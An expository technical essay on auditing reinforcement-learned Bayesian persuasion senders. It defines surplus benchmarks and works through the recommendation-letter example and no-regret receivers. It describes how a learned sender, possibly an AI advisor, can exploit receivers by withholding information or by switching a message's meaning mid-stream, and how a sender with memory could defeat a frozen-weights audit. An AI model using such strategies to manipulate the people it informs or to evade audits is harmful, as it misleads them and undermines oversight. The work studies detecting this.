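# Measuring whether a learned signaling scheme respects or exploits its receivers

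## What does a learned sender do, and what would it mean to exploit a receiver?

Bayesian persuasion, introduced in economics by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow in 2011, models how one party can influence another solely by controlling what the other learns. A sender observes some fact about the world and sends a message. A receiver sees the message but not the fact, then chooses an action that determines both parties' payoffs. The sender cannot act in the receiver's place, and in the basic model it cannot pay or punish the receiver, so it can only choose how much to reveal. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) gives the example of an online marketplace that sees demand across the whole site while its sellers choose what to stock and at what price. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian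 Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025) works through a similar case, in which a planner issues safety alerts to people with errands of their own.

In the original model, an economist solves for the sender's best policy. More recently, researchers have let the policy emerge from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks as both sender and receiver. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Information Asymmetries and Transparency* lists extending automated persuasion to more complex agents, including language-model agents, among the work the foundation would like to fund. Nobody specifies the policy that such training produces. The sender learns whatever earns it reward, and the receiver's interests shape the policy only as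 far as the sender needs the receiver to go along. An outside auditor who wants to know whether the sender serves its receivers therefore has to measure it.

### States, messages and obedience

The world is in one of finitely many states. Before anything happens both parties hold the same prior, the probability $P(s)$ of each state $s$. A signaling scheme $\varphi$ gives, for every state, a probability for each message: $\varphi(m \mid s)$ is the chance that the sender sends $m$ when the state is $s$. The sender commits to a scheme and tells the receiver what it is. Then the state comes up, the sender looks at it and draws a message according to the scheme, and the receiver, who knows the scheme but not the state, updates by Bayes' rule:

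$$P(s \mid m) = \frac{P(s)\,\varphi(m \mid s)}{\sum_{s'} P(s')\,\varphi(m \mid s')}$$

After receiving message $m$, the receiver holds the posterior $P(s \mid m)$. The receiver's payoff from action $a$ in state $s$ is $v(s,a)$, and the sender's is $u(s,a)$. The receiver's best response to $m$ is the action that maximizes $\sum_s P(s \mid m)\,v(s,a)$. If two actions tie, the usual convention has the receiver choose the one the sender prefers. This convention matters when the sender is learned.

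A scheme cannot shift the receiver's beliefs on average. The posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of their messages, average to the prior, a condition economists call Bayes plausibility. If one message raises the probability the receiver assigns to a state, another must therefore lower it. Conversely, as Lin and Chen (2024) explain in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, any collection of posteriors that averages to the prior corresponds to some scheme.

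Messages can be anything at all, but to find the sender's best scheme it is enough to look at messages that name an action. If two messages lead the receiver to the same action, the sender can merge them and nobody's behaviour changes, so it never needs more messages than the receiver has actions. A scheme of this kind is obedient when a receiver who knows it does best by following every recommendation. For each recommended action $a$ and each alternative $a'$, that means

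$$\sum_s P(s)\,\varphi(a \mid s)\,\bigl[v(s,a) - v(s,a')\bigr] \ge 0$$

This inequality is the best-response condition with the denominator cleared. Dividing by the total probability of recommending $a$ turns $P(s)\,\varphi(a \mid s)$ into the posterior $P(s \mid a)$. The inequality then means that, given the recommendation, $a$ is worth at least as much to the receiver as $a'$.

The sender-optimal scheme solves the following problem:

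$$\max_{\varphi}\ \sum_{s,a} P(s)\,\varphi(a \mid s)\,u(s,a) \quad \text{subject to obedience for all } a, a'$$

along with the requirement that the probabilities $\varphi(a \mid s)$ be non-negative and sum to one in each state. Those probabilities are the only unknowns. Everything else is a fixed number, so the objective and the constraints are all linear and an ordinary linear program finds the answer. The receiver's payoff $v$ appears in the constraints and nowhere else. A sender that solves this problem leaves the receiver with more than obedience requires only when doing so happens to raise its own payoff as well.

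### The recommendation letter

Suppose a professor knows whether each student is strong or weak, and either recommends the student to a firm or doesn't. One student in three is strong. The firm gets $+1$ for hiring a strong student, $-1$ for hiring a weak one and $0$ for not hiring, while the professor gets $1$ for every hire. This example is standard in this field. Lin and colleagues trained senders on it with these same numbers, as did Sreenivas and Larson.

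Let $x$ be the probability that the professor recommends a strong student and $y$ the probability for a weak one. If the firm hires exactly the students the professor recommends, the professor earns $x/3 + 2y/3$ per student and the firm earns $x/3 - 2y/3$. We compare five schemes.

| Scheme | Strong students recommended ($x$) | Weak students recommended ($y$) | Chance that a recommended student is strong | Payoffs (sender, receiver) |
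|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | none | none | no recommendations | (0, 0) |
| Open | all | none | 1 | (1/3, 1/3) |
| Half-way | all | a quarter | 2/3 | (1/2, 1/6) |
| Sender-optimal | all | half | 1/2 | (2/3, 0) |
| Cautious | half | none | 1 | (1/6, 1/6) |

Under Silent, the firm knows only the prior. Hiring a student at random has an expected payoff of $1/3 - 2/3 = -1/3$, so the firm hires nobody and both sides get nothing. The same would happen if the professor praised every student. Under Open, the firm hires only the strong third.

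Under Cautious, every recommendation is accurate, but half of the strong students don't get one. A student without a recommendation is strong with probability only 1/5, so the firm is right not to hire them. As a result, the firm misses out on those strong students and the professor places fewer students.

### Deriving the sender-optimal scheme

There are two recommendations and so two obedience inequalities. For "hire" to be worth following, the firm's gain over not hiring must not be negative:

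$$\tfrac{1}{3}x \cdot (1 - 0) + \tfrac{2}{3}y \cdot (-1 - 0) \ge 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x \ge 2y$$

For "don't hire" to be worth following, the firm must not prefer to hire the students left over:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1-x)(0 - 1) + \tfrac{2}{3}(1-y)(0 + 1) \ge 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad 1 + x \ge 2y$$

Any scheme with $x \ge 2y$ satisfies this automatically, so only the "hire" inequality matters.

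The professor maximizes $(x + 2y)/3$. Since $2y$ can be at most $x$, this payoff is at most $2x/3$, which is at most $2/3$ because $x$ is a probability. Setting $x = 1$ and $y = 1/2$ achieves this maximum and gives the firm a payoff of $1/3 - 1/3 = 0$.

A third of the professor's students deserve a letter. The professor can recommend all of them and up to half of the weak students, an equal number, while keeping the odds that a recommended student is strong at least even. Sreenivas and Larson's rule for any prior $p_0$ up to one half is to recommend every strong student and recommend weak ones with probability $p_0/(1-p_0)$, which is one half at $p_0 = 1/3$.

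The firm in the textbook model knows the scheme, so it correctly takes a letter to mean "even odds". In that sense the letter is not a lie, although *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the optimal commitment as deliberately noisy and speaks of "a calibrated lie", and Lin and colleagues also use the word. The firm does lose the ability to tell the strong half of the pool from the weak half.

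At even odds the firm is also indifferent between hiring and not, so it hires only because of the tie-breaking convention. Lin and colleagues avoid the tie by having the professor recommend weak students with probability $1/2 - \epsilon$, for a small $\epsilon$. This gives the professor a payoff of $2/3 - 2\epsilon/3$ and the firm a payoff of $2\epsilon/3$. Half-way is the case $\epsilon = 1/4$ and Open is the case $\epsilon = 1/2$, so these schemes lie on a line along which any gain for the firm is an equal loss for the professor. Cautious lies off that line, and both parties do better under Open.

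### When the scheme is a trained network

The textbook professor announces a scheme and keeps to it, and the result depends on that commitment. Suppose the professor is free to deviate, but the firm believes it faces the sender-optimal scheme and hires everyone with a letter. The scheme prescribes a coin toss for a weak student, but a letter earns the professor 1 and no letter earns 0, so the professor would rather write one for every weak student. A firm that expects this relies on its prior and hires nobody. Economists call communication without commitment cheap talk, and with these payoffs no hiring is the only outcome that cheap talk between rational players can sustain. *Information Bargaining* (2025) makes the general point that a receiver has to know the scheme to compute a best response, and it knows the scheme only because the sender is assumed to be committed to it.

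Economists have looked for substitutes for commitment. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that a sender who discloses verifiable evidence can still reach the commitment payoff under certain conditions, for instance when the receiver has an action that punishes the sender. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who can run extra experiments in private and choose which outcomes to show. This sender falls short of the commitment payoff in every equilibrium if it stands to gain from such selection and the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra experiments the sender can run. Neither result helps much with a network that emits a 0 or a 1, because a bare symbol isn't verifiable evidence.

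Reputation is the other traditional substitute, since a sender who meets many receivers may use the scheme it announced to protect its reputation. Lin and colleagues object that this works only if past receivers can inform future ones. Otherwise, the sender can claim a respectable scheme while using an exploitative one. They drop the announcement and let the sender and receiver learn from repeated play.

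The lack of an announcement is less of an obstacle for the auditor than it sounds, because once training ends and the weights are fixed, the network is a signaling scheme as defined above. Given a state, it returns a distribution over messages. In that sense the network has committed to a scheme, although nobody has told the receiver what the scheme is.

The receiver must learn what the messages mean because their labels don't indicate it. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the professor learned to send 1 for strong students under some random seeds and 0 under others, and the firm trained alongside it interpreted the messages correctly in both cases. An auditor who assumed that 1 meant "recommend" would have misread some of the runs. A message's meaning is the posterior it induces, which the auditor has to compute from the scheme.

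Learning from experience also makes the tie at the sender-optimal scheme a practical problem. Probine and colleagues study a receiver that sees the true state after each round and estimates posteriors by counting. Their bound on the sender's loss, compared with facing a receiver that knows the scheme, shrinks as the receiver gathers more rounds and grows as the posteriors approach the point where the receiver would switch actions. The sender-optimal scheme for the letter puts the posterior exactly at that point, where the bound guarantees nothing. If a firm judges letters by the share of past letters that went to strong students, the true share is one half. Over a long record, the observed share therefore falls below half about half of the time, and the firm then stops hiring. The professor's payoff drops from 2/3 to about 1/3, no better than under Open. Under Half-way the true share is 2/3,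 and such mistakes die out as the record grows. A sender that trains against such a receiver therefore has a selfish reason to be somewhat more informative than the linear program's solution.

Both policies also change during training. Early on, the sender's messages are close to random, so a receiver that learns from them learns to ignore them. The sender then gains nothing by making them informative, and neither side can fix this by changing its policy alone. To address this, Lin and colleagues compute the sender's updates through the receiver's policy, so that each update accounts for how a changed message would change the receiver's action. They also add a penalty whenever the scheme violates a version of obedience suited to learning. The penalty matters to an auditor because it gives the sender a respect for the receiver's incentives that the sender's own reward did not.

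A receiver may not comply even when the scheme is obedient. If it maximizes its long-run reward, as reinforcement learners usually do, it can try to force the professor to reveal more later by refusing to hire now. Lin and colleagues raise this possibility and note that the receiver's optimal policy is then undefined in their setting.

A sender that changes its scheme over time can also profit from a receiver that is slow to adapt. Suppose a professor uses Open for the first $N$ students and then recommends everybody, while a firm keeps hiring as long as recommended students have been worth hiring on average. The firm gains $N/3$ in the first phase, then loses $1/3$ per student in the second, so its average reaches zero after another $N$ students. Over the whole run the professor averages 2/3 and the firm 0, the same as under the sender-optimal scheme. An auditor who sampled only one phase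 would miss this, finding either honest recommendations or a firm that loses money on average by trusting them.

Here the professor does no better than with commitment, but in other settings it could. Lin and Chen show that the most a sender can earn in the long run depends on how the receiver learns. A receiver has no swap regret if, in hindsight, it could not have gained much by systematically replacing one of its actions with another after a given message. Against such a receiver, the sender's average payoff can exceed its commitment optimum only by a margin that vanishes over time. Receivers that favour whichever action has the best historical average lack this protection, and Lin and Chen construct a persuasion problem in which the sender gets significantly more than the commitment optimum from them.

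### Three things "exploit" can mean

Lin and Chen call that last case exploitation, meaning that the sender gets more than it could from a receiver that responds perfectly. This definition concerns the sender's payoff. In the letter example it does imply harm to the firm, because only a third of the students are strong, so a professor who places more than two thirds of the class must be placing more weak students than strong ones. But people who worry about learned senders are usually concerned about the receiver, and a receiver can have at least three different complaints.

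A receiver may be worse off than if the sender had stayed silent. No entry in the firm's column is below 0, so none of the five schemes does this to a firm that knows the scheme and responds well. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) gives the classical reason, which is that such a receiver can always ignore the signal and take its default action. But a firm that keeps trusting letters after the professor has begun to recommend everybody loses $1/3$ per student. To check for this harm, the auditor compares what the receiver actually earns with the no-information benchmark, the most it could earn by acting on the prior alone.

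A receiver may instead complain that the sender withheld information it could have used. The standard here is the full-disclosure benchmark, the receiver's best payoff when it learns the state. The firm would earn 1/3 under Open. It earns 1/6 under Half-way and under Cautious, and nothing under Sender-optimal, which by this standard is as bad as Silent. Half-way and Cautious score the same even though the professor withholds in opposite ways, mixing weak students in with the strong under Half-way and leaving strong students among the weak under Cautious.

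Or the receiver may accept that it gained but object to how much more the sender gained. Half-way and Cautious differ in this respect. The firm gets 1/6 under both, but the professor gets 1/2 under Half-way and only 1/6 under Cautious. Under Sender-optimal, the professor takes the whole gain. Lin and colleagues concede that the receiver is in a relatively weak position in equilibrium, because a rational receiver complies for even a slight improvement. Sreenivas and Larson say "fairness" suffers when their sender can charge for information and extracts much of the receiver's surplus. To judge this complaint, the auditor needs both the receiver's and the sender's payoffs, in comparable units, and some view of what a fair division would be, on which there is no agreement.

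## Is the receiver better off than with no message at all?

Written as a formula, the no-information benchmark is

$$V_0 = \max_a \sum_s P(s)\,v(s,a)$$

In the letter example $V_0 = 0$. An auditor can compare two quantities with this benchmark. The potential surplus is what a receiver would gain over $V_0$ if it knew the scheme and chose the best action after every message:

$$\text{potential surplus} = \sum_m \max_a \sum_s P(s)\,\varphi(m \mid s)\,v(s,a) \;-\; V_0$$

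The realized surplus is what the actual receiver gains. If $\rho(a \mid m)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ after message $m$, then

$$\text{realized surplus} = \sum_m \sum_a \rho(a \mid m) \sum_s P(s)\,\varphi(m \mid s)\,v(s,a) \;-\; V_0$$

The second formula replaces the best response in the first with the receiver's actual responses. These can't do better than the best response, so the realized surplus is never larger than the potential surplus. The gap between them is what the receiver loses by misreading the messages or using them badly.

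### A perfect receiver never loses

Let $a_0$ be an action that earns $V_0$ on the prior. After any message $m$, the best action is at least as good as $a_0$:

$$\max_a \sum_s P(s)\,\varphi(m \mid s)\,v(s,a) \;\ge\; \sum_s P(s)\,\varphi(m \mid s)\,v(s,a_0)$$

Summing this inequality over all messages turns the right-hand side into $\sum_s P(s)\,v(s,a_0) = V_0$, because the probabilities $\varphi(m \mid s)$ sum to one in each state. The potential surplus is therefore never negative. It is zero exactly when $a_0$ remains a best response after every message the sender uses.

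The proof assumes nothing about the sender, which is a problem for the auditor. Consider a professor who recommends every weak student and no strong ones. A firm that knows this hires the students without letters and earns 1/3, as it would under Open, so the scheme has a potential surplus of 1/3. A firm that takes letters at face value hires exactly the weak students and loses 2/3 per student, the worst result the payoffs allow. An audit that assumes a perfect receiver would still give this professor the highest possible score, because it measures how useful the messages could be and cannot detect harm under any scheme.

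### Why a self-interested sender often leaves exactly zero

Suppose the receiver has two actions, "act" and "don't act", and the sender gains from "act" in every state. Suppose also that the receiver wouldn't act on the prior alone. (If it would, the sender does best by saying nothing useful, and the surplus is zero anyway.) Let $d(s)$ be the receiver's gain from acting rather than not acting in state $s$, and let $\varphi(1 \mid s)$ be the probability that the sender recommends acting. A receiver that follows an obedient scheme earns

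$$V_0 + \sum_s P(s)\,\varphi(1 \mid s)\,d(s)$$

The sum is the left-hand side of the obedience inequality for "act", so in this setting the receiver's surplus equals the slack in that inequality. In the letter example, both equal $(x - 2y)/3$, the firm's payoff.

If the slack were positive, the sender could do better. A receiver told to act in every state would refuse, so there must be some state in which the sender doesn't always recommend acting. The sender could recommend acting slightly more often in that state, still satisfy the inequality and increase its payoff. A sender-optimal scheme therefore leaves no slack, and the receiver does exactly as well as it would with no message, so a surplus of zero doesn't distinguish a professor who persuades as well as possible from one who never writes a letter.

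This zero depends on a receiver that responds perfectly. Imagine a firm whose payoff falls short of the best response by up to $\delta$ per student, in ways the professor can't predict. If the scheme leaves the firm a surplus of $s$, the firm can turn away a fraction $\delta/s$ of the recommended students within that allowance. A professor who recommends every strong student places $2/3 - s$ of the class when the firm complies, so he can count on only $(2/3 - s)(1 - \delta/s)$. The best choice is $s = \sqrt{2\delta/3}$, which guarantees him

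$$\tfrac{2}{3} - 2\sqrt{2\delta/3} + \delta$$

Lin and Chen derive the same expression, for a general prior, as an upper bound on what the sender can guarantee itself with these payoffs. At $\delta = 0.01$ the professor secures about 0.51 instead of 0.67 and leaves the firm a surplus of about 0.08, roughly a quarter of what the firm would get under Open. The slightly unreliable firm does better than the perfect one, which gets no surplus.

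### Bits to guess, and a limit on the surplus

With more than two actions, a sender-optimal scheme can leave the receiver better off than with no message. How much better off is hard to say in general, but *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) answers the question for one family of problems, intended as a model of an AI system advising a human user. The state is a string of $n$ bits. The receiver guesses every bit and earns 1 for each correct guess. The sender sees the string and earns 1 for each bit the receiver guesses to be 1, whether or not the guess is correct.

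Let $p_i$ be the prior probability that bit $i$ is 1. Without a message the receiver guesses the likelier value of each bit, so its benchmark is $R_0 = \sum_i \max(p_i, 1 - p_i)$, which is at least $n/2$. Several schemes may be optimal for the sender, and $R_{\max}$ is the receiver's payoff under the one that suits it best. Yachbes and Tardos prove that

$$R_{\max} \le \frac{n + R_0}{2}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{R_{\max}}{R_0} \le \frac{3}{2}$$

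Full disclosure would earn the receiver $n$, so by the first bound, an optimal sender gives the receiver at most half of what full disclosure would add.

The proof starts from a trade-off between the two payoffs. On each bit, the receiver gets a point for a correct guess and the sender gets a point for a guess of 1, and these points add up to at most one plus the bit's true value. Summed over the string, the expected payoffs total at most $n + \sum_i p_i$, so any payoff the sender is guaranteed lowers the upper bound on the receiver's.

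To find how much the sender is sure of getting, Yachbes and Tardos give it a simple scheme. The sender looks at the true string, draws a second string independently from the prior, and sends both without indicating which is real. The receiver then gives each string even odds, so it is willing to guess 1 wherever either of them has a 1. This earns the sender $\sum_i (2p_i - p_i^2)$, which is at least

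$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \bigl[\min(1, 2p_i) + p_i\bigr]$$

A sender-optimal scheme earns at least $\sum_i p_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \min(p_i, 1-p_i)$. Subtracting this amount from $n + \sum_i p_i$ leaves $n - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \min(p_i, 1-p_i)$. Since $\sum_i \min(p_i, 1-p_i) = n - R_0$, the difference equals $\tfrac{1}{2}(n + R_0)$, which gives the bound.

When the bits are independent, the receiver gains nothing. The sender can make a separate recommendation for each bit. If the bit is likely to be 1, the sender always recommends guessing 1. Otherwise, it recommends 1 whenever the bit is 1, and just often enough when the bit is 0 that a recommendation of 1 is right half the time. If the bits are only nearly independent, so that every string has at least $1 - \eta$ times the probability it would have under independence, the receiver's surplus is at most $\eta n$.

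Correlation can help the receiver because the sender can't always adjust one bit's odds without changing another's. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-bit prior in which the string is 010111 with probability 0.3, 001000 or 111000 with probability 0.2 each, and 100110, 100011 or 100101 with probability 0.1 each. The receiver's no-message benchmark is 3.1 correct guesses on average. If the sender could handle each bit separately, it would get 5.8 guesses of 1 on average, but Yachbes and Tardos prove that no obedient scheme gets more than 5. In their scheme, the receiver gains the 0.8 that the sender loses and averages 3.9 correct guesses, which is 39/31 or about 1.26 times its benchmark. For example, one message narrows the string down to 100101 or 100110, so the receiver knows the first four bits and is unsure only of the last two.

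The best possible constant is between 39/31 and 3/2, but its exact value is unknown. An auditor should be careful with these figures because $R_{\max}$ uses the sender-optimal scheme that is best for the receiver, and training may not find that one. The ratio also depends on the zero point of the payoff scale. Adding a constant to all the receiver's payoffs changes it, and it is undefined for the letter, where the benchmark is 0. The surplus, which is the difference between the payoffs, doesn't have this problem.

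### How actual receivers fall below the benchmark

If an Open professor starts recommending everybody and the firm keeps trusting the letters, the firm's realized surplus is $-1/3$ per student. The potential surplus of the new scheme is 0, so the loss comes entirely from the firm's outdated reading of the letters.

A receiver can also lose even when it knows the scheme. Suppose the professor recommends every strong student and three quarters of the weak ones. Letters then go to $1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6$ of the class, and a student with a letter is strong with probability 0.4. That is higher than the prior of 1/3 but still too low to justify hiring. A firm that overreacts to the letter and hires anyway earns $1/3 - 1/2 = -1/6$.

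Underreacting is safe by comparison. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* studies a receiver that moves only part of the way from the prior $\mu_0$ to the correct posterior $\nu$. It acts on the belief

$$\hat\nu = \alpha\,\nu + (1 - \alpha)\,\mu_0, \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1$$

where $\alpha = 1$ is Bayes' rule and a small $\alpha$ describes a receiver that discounts most of what it hears. Pan and co-authors prove that such a receiver never falls below its no-information benchmark, whatever scheme it faces.

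The reason is that the advantage of the receiver's action $a$ over its default $a_0$ is a linear function of the belief. This advantage can't be positive at the prior, where $a_0$ is best, or negative at $\hat\nu$, where the receiver chose $a$. The correct posterior $\nu$ lies on the line from the prior through $\hat\nu$, beyond $\hat\nu$, so the advantage can't be negative there either. For a receiver that overreacts, the correct posterior lies between the prior and its belief, and the argument fails. The firm in the previous example would need to move at least two and a half times as far from the prior as Bayes' rule prescribes to get from 1/3 to 1/2.

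A receiver that underreacts may still waste good information. Under Half-way, a letter raises the chance that a student is strong from 1/3 to 2/3, but a firm with $\alpha$ below 1/2 doesn't update its belief enough to hire. It earns 0 instead of the 1/6 it could have earned.

A sender who knows about the receiver's bias can leave the receiver better or worse off than a sender who doesn't, as an example from Pan and co-authors shows. The interesting state has prior probability 0.1. The receiver can do nothing, for a payoff of 0, take a moderate action, with a payoff of 4 in that state and $-1$ otherwise, or take a bold action, with a payoff of 54 in that state and $-51$ otherwise. The sender most wants the bold action. If it mistakes the receiver for a Bayesian, it uses a message that raises the correct posterior to 0.5. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the receiver does nothing in response to this message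 and gets a surplus of 0. A sender who knows $\alpha$ has to raise the correct posterior to 0.6 to get even the moderate action, which gives the receiver a surplus of 1/3. At $\alpha = 1/3$, the receiver's surplus is 0.3 with the mistaken sender and only 0.25 with the informed one.

With the stronger message in the same example, a Bayesian receiver would take the bold action and gain 2 on average. An auditor who reported only the potential surplus would credit the sender with six times what the actual receiver gets.

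The guarantee for underreacting receivers doesn't cover the firm with outdated trust, even though one might call that firm slow to react. When the professor recommends everyone, a letter carries no information, so the correct posterior equals the prior and any increase in confidence is an overreaction.

### Receivers that learn while the sender changes

If a receiver learns with no regret, its average payoff can fall below the no-information benchmark $V_0$ only by a margin that vanishes with time. Lin and Chen work with such receivers, whose long-run average payoff is at least that of any fixed rule from messages to actions, even one chosen with hindsight. One such rule is to ignore the messages and always take $a_0$. This rule earns $V_0$ on average however the sender behaves, because the sender doesn't control the states.

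This protects the receiver on average, but not over every period. A firm that first gains from an Open professor and then loses to one who recommends everybody can break even overall. But if a second firm copied the first firm's hiring habits just before the change, the second firm takes the losses while the first keeps its gains.

Whether the sender can get more than the sender-optimal value depends on the exact learning rule. The basic results come from ordinary repeated games, in which a leader plays against a learner. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that the leader can get arbitrarily close to its commitment value against any no-regret learner, provided that none of the learner's actions is redundant. The leader can't get more than this value in the long run if the learner also has no swap regret, the stronger property introduced above.

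The sender can't get more against a learner with just two actions either. Such a learner can deviate in only three ways: always take the first action, always take the second, or exchange them. The regret for exchanging them is the sum of the other two regrets, so a learner without regret also has no swap regret. The firm in the letter example has two actions, so if it runs a no-regret rule separately for students with and without letters, the professor can't average more than 2/3 however he varies his standards.

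The limit can fail with only three actions. Many standard algorithms, including multiplicative weights and EXP3, are mean-based, meaning they nearly always choose the action with the highest total payoff so far. The Lin and Chen example mentioned earlier, in which such a receiver loses out, adapts a game from Deng and colleagues. It has two equally likely states, and $g$ is a small positive number.

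| Payoffs (sender, receiver) | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | (0, $g$) | (−2, −1) | (−2, 0) |
| State B | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |

The sender gains only when the receiver plays R in state B. But the receiver prefers M if it thinks B is more likely than A, and if B is no more likely than A, the sender's expected payoff from R is not positive. The sender therefore gets 0 with commitment.

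Against a mean-based receiver the sender can do better by changing the meaning of a message half-way through. In the first half it sends message 1 in state A and message 2 in state B, and the receiver learns to answer L and M. In the second half it sends message 1 in state B and a new message 3 in state A. After message 1, L now loses 1 each time and soon exhausts its small credit. M would be the right answer, but it has a long record of losses from the first half, so the receiver settles on R, with a record of zero, for nearly all of the remaining time. The sender collects 2 in about a quarter of all rounds, or 1/2 per round on average. (Lin and Chen have the sender reuse message 2 for state A and arrive at the same 1/2. With the payoffs as printed, that would cost the sender 2 each time the receiver answered M, so this version uses a new message.)

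The receiver averages about 1/4 in this version, above its no-message benchmark of 0, even though the sender gets more than any commitment could give it. A receiver that kept up would have averaged about 1/2, because the messages fully reveal the state in each half. The receiver clearly has swap regret, since it would have done better to answer message 1 with M every time it answered with R.

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) constructs a similar case in which the sender issues probability forecasts, and a two-phase strategy again earns more than the persuasion value against a mean-based receiver. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows a converse to the result on swap regret, that for any learner without low swap regret, there is some game in which a leader can get substantially more than its commitment value.

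Low swap regret doesn't fully protect the receiver. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the leader's advantage may shrink very slowly, and that games in which the learner has private information require stronger conditions. Lin and Chen's limit also assumes a receiver without private information, so it wouldn't cover a firm that knows things about its vacancies that the professor doesn't. A neural network trained as a receiver doesn't usually come with a regret guarantee, so the auditor has to measure what the network earns.

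### Retraining the receiver against a frozen sender

A negative realized surplus means that the receiver would have done better without the messages. The messages may be worthless, or the receiver may be misreading useful ones. To find out which, the auditor can freeze the sender's weights and train a new receiver from scratch against the fixed scheme.

This works because, in Lin and Chen's analysis, a learner's average regret under a fixed scheme equals the best response's payoff minus the learner's own. So as the regret vanishes, the learner's surplus approaches the potential surplus. The table applies the procedure to the letter.

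| Professor's scheme | What the firm does at first | Surplus at first | Surplus after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends everyone | Hires everyone with a letter | −1/3 | 0 |
| Recommends all strong and three quarters of weak students | Hires everyone with a letter | −1/6 | 0 |
| Recommends only the weak students | Hires everyone with a letter | −2/3 | 1/3 |
| Half-way | Hires nobody | 0 | 1/6 |
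| Sender-optimal | Hires everyone with a letter | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, retraining stops the loss but produces no gain. The firm had trusted letters that it couldn't profit from, and it avoids the loss by ignoring them. In the third row, the letters were fully informative, but the firm interpreted them backwards. The last two rows start from the same surplus, but only the Half-way professor's letters contained useful information that the firm failed to use.

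If the auditor knows the payoffs and can list the states and messages, the formula for potential surplus gives the last column without retraining. Retraining is for senders with too many messages to list, but more messages also take longer to learn. Lin and Chen's regret bound for a learner that treats each message separately grows with the number of messages. If the receiver stops learning early or gets stuck on a poor policy, the retrained figure understates the potential surplus. Sampling error aside, that figure is a lower bound on the potential surplus, so a result near zero is weak evidence that the scheme is useless.

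Freezing the weights may also not be enough to keep the scheme fixed. A network with memory can behave like the professor who uses Open for the first $N$ students and recommends everybody afterwards, without any change in its weights. The auditor has to fix the history the network sees as well as its weights, and repeat the test at several points in the sequence.

Even then, a good result after retraining doesn't rule out exploitation. In the three-action example, a receiver retrained in either half would find the messages fully informative and earn about 1/2. The sender gained from the change between the halves, and the original receiver lost because it was still acting on what it had learned before. That loss shows up only in the original receiver's realized surplus, measured over the whole interaction.

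## How far short of full disclosure does the receiver fall, and is full disclosure the right standard?

Written out, the full-disclosure benchmark is

$$V_1 = \sum_s P(s)\,\max_a v(s,a)$$

The recovered fraction compares what a scheme offers the receiver with what full disclosure would offer:

$$\text{recovered fraction} = \frac{\text{potential surplus}}{V_1 - V_0}$$

The ratio of the potential surplus to $V_1 - V_0$ lies between 0 and 1. The potential surplus is never negative, and it can't exceed $V_1 - V_0$ because choosing one action per message never beats choosing one per state. In the letter example, $V_1 - V_0$ is 1/3.

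| Scheme | Potential surplus | Shortfall from full disclosure | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Open | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Half-way | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Sender-optimal | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Cautious | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

A sender-optimal scheme can score above 0. In the six-bit guessing problem that Yachbes and Tardos constructed, the receiver makes 0.8 more correct guesses under this scheme than under silence, and would make 2.9 more under full disclosure, so the recovered fraction is about 0.28.

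The auditor can also divide the realized surplus by the same denominator. This realized fraction can be negative. A firm that keeps trusting a professor who recommends everybody scores $-1$, and a firm that hires exactly the weak students scores $-2$.

### Which payoffs the auditor needs

Suppose the auditor has the receiver's payoffs in the wrong units, and has also left out something that depends on the state but not on the receiver's action. The true payoffs are then

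$$v'(s,a) = c\,v(s,a) + g(s), \qquad c > 0$$

The receiver has the same best responses under $v'$ as under $v$. Its expected payoff under any scheme becomes $c$ times the old one plus $\sum_s P(s)\,g(s)$. The sum is the same for every scheme, so it cancels when the auditor subtracts $V_0$, and $c$ cancels in the division.

For example, suppose strong graduates raise the firm's profits by 3 each whether or not the firm hires them. The firm now earns 1 under Silent, 7/6 under Half-way and 4/3 under Open. It earns seven eighths as much under Half-way as under Open, up from half before, but the recovered fraction is still 1/2.

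Setting $g(s) = -v(s,a_0)$ turns every payoff into its difference from the payoff of the default action $a_0$. So the auditor needs to know only how much better or worse each action is than the default in each state, up to a common scale. For the firm, the auditor needs to know only that hiring a weak student loses as much as hiring a strong one gains.

A term that depends on the action can change the fraction. If the government pays the firm 1/2 for every hire, the firm hires everybody by default, and the fraction rises to 3/4 for Half-way and falls to 1/4 for Cautious.

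Because the fraction has no units, an auditor can use it to compare receivers with very different stakes but can't tell from it how large those stakes are. A fraction of 1/2 could mean a loss of a few cents or of a year's income.

### When information is worth almost nothing

If one action is best in every state, as hiring would be if the firm also profited from weak students, then $V_1 = V_0$ and the fraction is 0/0. In that case, no scheme could help or hurt a firm that responds well.

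Near this point the fraction is defined but hard to measure. If only one student in a hundred is strong, full disclosure is worth 0.01 per student, so an error of 0.005 in the firm's measured payoff shifts the fraction by 0.5. Even under Open, the firm's average over 400 students has a standard error of about 0.005. With one strong student in three, the same error shifts the fraction by only 0.015. An auditor should therefore report the surplus alongside the fraction, and put little weight on the fraction when the denominator is close in size to the measurement error.

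### A receiver that can't take everything in

Full disclosure is the best a single receiver can get if reading messages takes no effort. When reading does take effort, a receiver may skip some of what it gets, and a well-meaning sender may have a reason to provide less. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) studies a sender who wants the receiver to decide well but doesn't count the effort this takes. The receiver does count that effort, and can ignore any part of what the sender provides. Formally, it can choose any garbling of the sender's scheme, meaning any scheme obtained by adding noise to the messages without using further information about the state.

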